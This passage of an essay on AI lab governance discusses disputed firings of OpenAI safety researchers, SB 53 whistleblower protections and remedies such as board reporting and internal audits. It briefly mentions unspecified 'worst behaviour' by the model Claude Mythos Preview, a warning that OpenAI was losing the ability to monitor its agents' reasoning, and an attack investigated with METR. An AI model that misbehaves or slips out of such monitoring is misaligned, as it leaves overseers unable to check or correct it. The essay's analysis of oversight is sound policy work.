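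Aschenbrenner gives a different account in Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*. He had sent the directors a memo about security. OpenAI's leadership then made its displeasure clear, and human resources gave him an official warning. Months later, he shared a document on preparedness, safety and security with outside researchers, which he says was normal practice at the time, and OpenAI fired him. He says the company told him that the memo was why it fired him instead of giving him another warning. OpenAI told The New York Times that his concerns had not led to his departure.

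Aschenbrenner doesn't deny that he sent a document outside the company. The dispute is over whether he would have lost his job for it if he hadn't previously written to the board. Good evidence would be how OpenAI treated other employees who shared similar documents but had no history of friction with the company.

In early October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three more safety researchers: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been its main technical contact with METR during the investigation of the Hugging Face attack. In The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he says the company blamed the way he had communicated with METR, but didn't tell him what he had said wrong or put anything in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote. He believes he was really fired for warning for months that OpenAI was losing the ability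 to monitor what its agents think. Balesni says the company told him he talked too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies. According to the researchers' letter, reported in Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material.

OpenAI's research leaders replied that an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information and "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the researchers had described. Their statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, says OpenAI has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns, is "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes, and keeps individual employment matters private.

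Rob Wiblin, a podcast host at the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, thought the reasons for the dismissals seemed like a pretext, because OpenAI reportedly gave each researcher a different one in meetings that all began at 2 p.m. But he also mentions a later Wall Street Journal report that the dismissals grew out of an investigation into leaks. Simultaneous meetings would be ordinary if one investigation covered all three researchers, and they could have broken different rules. It would help to know when the investigation began, whom it covered, and what happened to anyone else it implicated.

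Nobody in this dispute says that the three lost their jobs for refusing to approve a model. The dispute affects sign-offs indirectly, through the colleagues who watched it and who can't see the evidence either. A cautious reviewer who believes OpenAI's account but doesn't know exactly what the three did may stop talking to outside evaluators altogether. Reviewers who believe the researchers may stop raising concerns as well. The three addressed their open letter to several bodies, including the Safety Advisory Group and the board's Safety and Security Committee, whose members can ask for the file and judge for themselves.

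### What California's whistleblower law covers

California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish their safety frameworks and protects some of their employees. It covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, which describes most in-house safety reviewers. It doesn't cover contractors, or an engineer on another team who notices that a test never took place.

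The employee needs reasonable cause to believe either that the company has broken SB 53 or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety through a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident of certain kinds will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The employee can report this to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a colleague with the authority to investigate or fix the problem. The company may not retaliate or use a contract to prevent the disclosure. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

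How well SB 53 protects a reviewer who reports a problem depends on what went wrong with the approval. If a large company releases a model without a review that its own framework requires, it has probably violated SB 53, which obliges it to follow that framework. A reviewer who reports this should be protected. But OpenAI's framework permits overrides, so a reviewer who reports one has no violation to point to and must show a substantial danger. A reviewer who says only "they gave us three days, and I signed because I was tired" may not qualify for protection.

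Journalists and outside evaluators aren't on SB 53's list of recipients either, so the law probably wouldn't protect a reviewer's conversation with METR unless the company's own rules allowed it. An older California law protects any employee who reports a suspected violation of law to the government or to a superior. That would help the engineer who noticed the missing test, but not someone complaining about a reckless decision that was lawful.

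Federal legislation could weaken these protections. According to Wiblin, Anthropic privately circulated a draft bill that would stop states from requiring AI companies to publish safety plans or report incidents. If California could no longer require a company to publish and follow a framework, breaking it would no longer be a violation that an employee could report, even if the whistleblower section survived. Anthropic has said it will rewrite the part of the draft that overrides state law.

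### The case for relying on employees

Some of this is a reason to move reviewers outside the company, but they would then lose daily contact with the model, which is how the worst behaviour of Claude Mythos Preview came to light. Employees also have bargaining power. Few people can do this work, rival companies want to hire them, and a new employer may replace the shares they forfeit. Wiblin argues that staff objections have achieved a remarkable amount for the modest effort put into them, partly because many people at these companies want to do the right thing and partly because the companies fear losing talent. OpenAI's rapid retreat over its exit agreements supports his view, although press coverage also contributed. A reviewer with several job offers may well be freer to refuse than an outside evaluator whose income depends on invitations from two or three companies.

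OpenAI's staff showed their power most clearly in the letter that helped bring Altman back. By threatening to leave, the signatories forced the board to reverse its most important decision within days. But they used that power to support the chief executive against directors who said they couldn't trust what he told them. Threats to leave help safety only if the people making them want what the safety reviewer wants, and many of OpenAI's employees build and sell products.

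More than 1,100 people signed a letter in July 2026 on pacing AI development. This suggests that concern about speed extends beyond a few dissidents, and a company could hardly punish so many people. A reviewer signing off on a release lacks that protection, because they usually act alone or with four or five others. They are also deciding on a specific model with a launch date. Someone might willingly sign a letter about the whole industry in July and still approve a doubtful model in August, because the letter has no consequences for their employer unless its rivals slow down too.

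A reviewer can also carry out a threat to resign only once. OpenAI lost about half of its safety staff in 2024 and went on releasing models. The departures may still have led to safeguards or delays that nobody announced. But if a company replaces its most worried reviewers with less worried ones, it may get approvals more easily.

### Remedies for each kind of dependence

Most proposals for making reviewers more independent deal with one or two of these problems and leave the rest:

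| Remedy | What it weakens | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting to the board | Executives' control over who reviews and who stays | The reviewer's shares, and loyalty to colleagues |
| A single fixed term | Fear that leadership won't renew the appointment | The need for another job when the term ends |
| Protected pay | Punishment through salary, bonus or ranking | Promotion and loyalty |
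| Recorded dissent | Executives' ability to override an objection quietly | Resentment of a reviewer whose name is on the objection |
| Rotating reviewers | Loyalty to one product team | Dependence on the same employer |
| Internal audit | Retaliation and skipped reviews that nobody notices | The auditors' own dependence on the company |

A reporting line to the board helps only if the directors respond. Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the factory that built the 737 MAX, warned Boeing's leaders in the summer of 2018 that schedule pressure was endangering safety, and asked them to pause production. After he retired, he wrote to the board on 19 February 2019. The second 737 MAX crash came less than three weeks later. He wrote again, and told the House Transportation Committee that no director ever answered. Dennis Muilenburg, then Boeing's chief executive, said the company had examined Pierson's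 concerns and added quality checks. The committee found no evidence that the production problems Pierson described had contributed to either crash, so a prompt reply might not have saved anyone. But Pierson couldn't find out whether anyone had even read his letter. A board that receives a reviewer's objection should have to answer it in writing before the launch.

Who can end a reviewer's term matters more than how long it lasts. A reviewer who serves a single three-year term and can be removed only by the board doesn't have to worry about renewal, unlike the members of OpenAI's advisory group. The company would still have to guarantee the reviewer a comparable job afterwards, or the reviewer will spend the last six months of the term trying to impress whoever might hire them next.

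Protecting reviewers' pay would address the weakness that the expert panel found at Boeing. The simplest way is to tie a reviewer's salary to the median for employees of the same grade and to exempt reviewers from managers' rankings. Shares are harder to deal with. A company could pay reviewers in cash or in a broad index fund, so that a delayed launch cost them nothing, but many would want compensation for giving up a possible fortune. A reviewer who already owns $5 million in company shares would have to sell them first.

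Recording dissent takes little effort and creates evidence. If a company dismisses a reviewer three months after a written objection, a court can at least see that the objection came first. Recording works better if every reviewer must write down a view, because then nobody has to choose to speak up and risk seeming difficult. The company can remove names from the version that product teams see, though in a group of five reviewers, those teams will often guess who objected.

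A reviewer who rotates every year may never learn where one kind of model tends to fail. The evidence that rotation works on its own is also poor. Gujarat's pollution auditors already had to rotate under the old rules, and they still invented readings.

An internal audit function would check whether the other measures were working. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) describe a team that reports directly to the board and, in principle, has unrestricted access to the company's information. Listed companies and banks have had such teams for decades. The auditors would examine whether the company's risk controls work, but would not approve launches.

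The proposal describes three levels of audit. Audits of the model test its dangerous abilities and safeguards. They provide the most direct evidence, but they are expensive, can delay releases and go out of date quickly. Audits of the surrounding systems cover matters such as access controls and monitoring. Audits of governance examine board oversight, release decisions, how staff can escalate concerns, and the controls on overrides. Governance audits are the most relevant to sign-offs, and Gomez and colleagues rate them the cheapest, the slowest to go out of date and the least disruptive to launches.

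In-house auditors have more access, but they depend on the company for their jobs, much as the reviewers do. An outside firm is more independent, but giving it the same access creates a greater security risk. Gomez and colleagues favour a mixture, in which a chief audit executive on the staff brings in outside specialists. The board would have to control that executive's appointment and pay, because otherwise the executive would face much the same pressure as the reviewers.

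An annual audit would also come too late to stop a release. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models come out roughly every 110 days, so each audit would look back on about three releases. It could still change how reviewers expect the company to treat them.

Auditors with access to personnel files could also test for retaliation, which outside evaluators can hardly do. For reviewers who objected to a launch, they could compare the next two years of employment records with those of colleagues at the same grade who didn't object. One company would have too few objectors to support firm statistical conclusions. If it had eight and promoted none of them, while promoting 30% of their colleagues, chance alone would produce that result about 6% of the time. The auditors could then read those eight files and ask each manager why the reviewer wasn't promoted.
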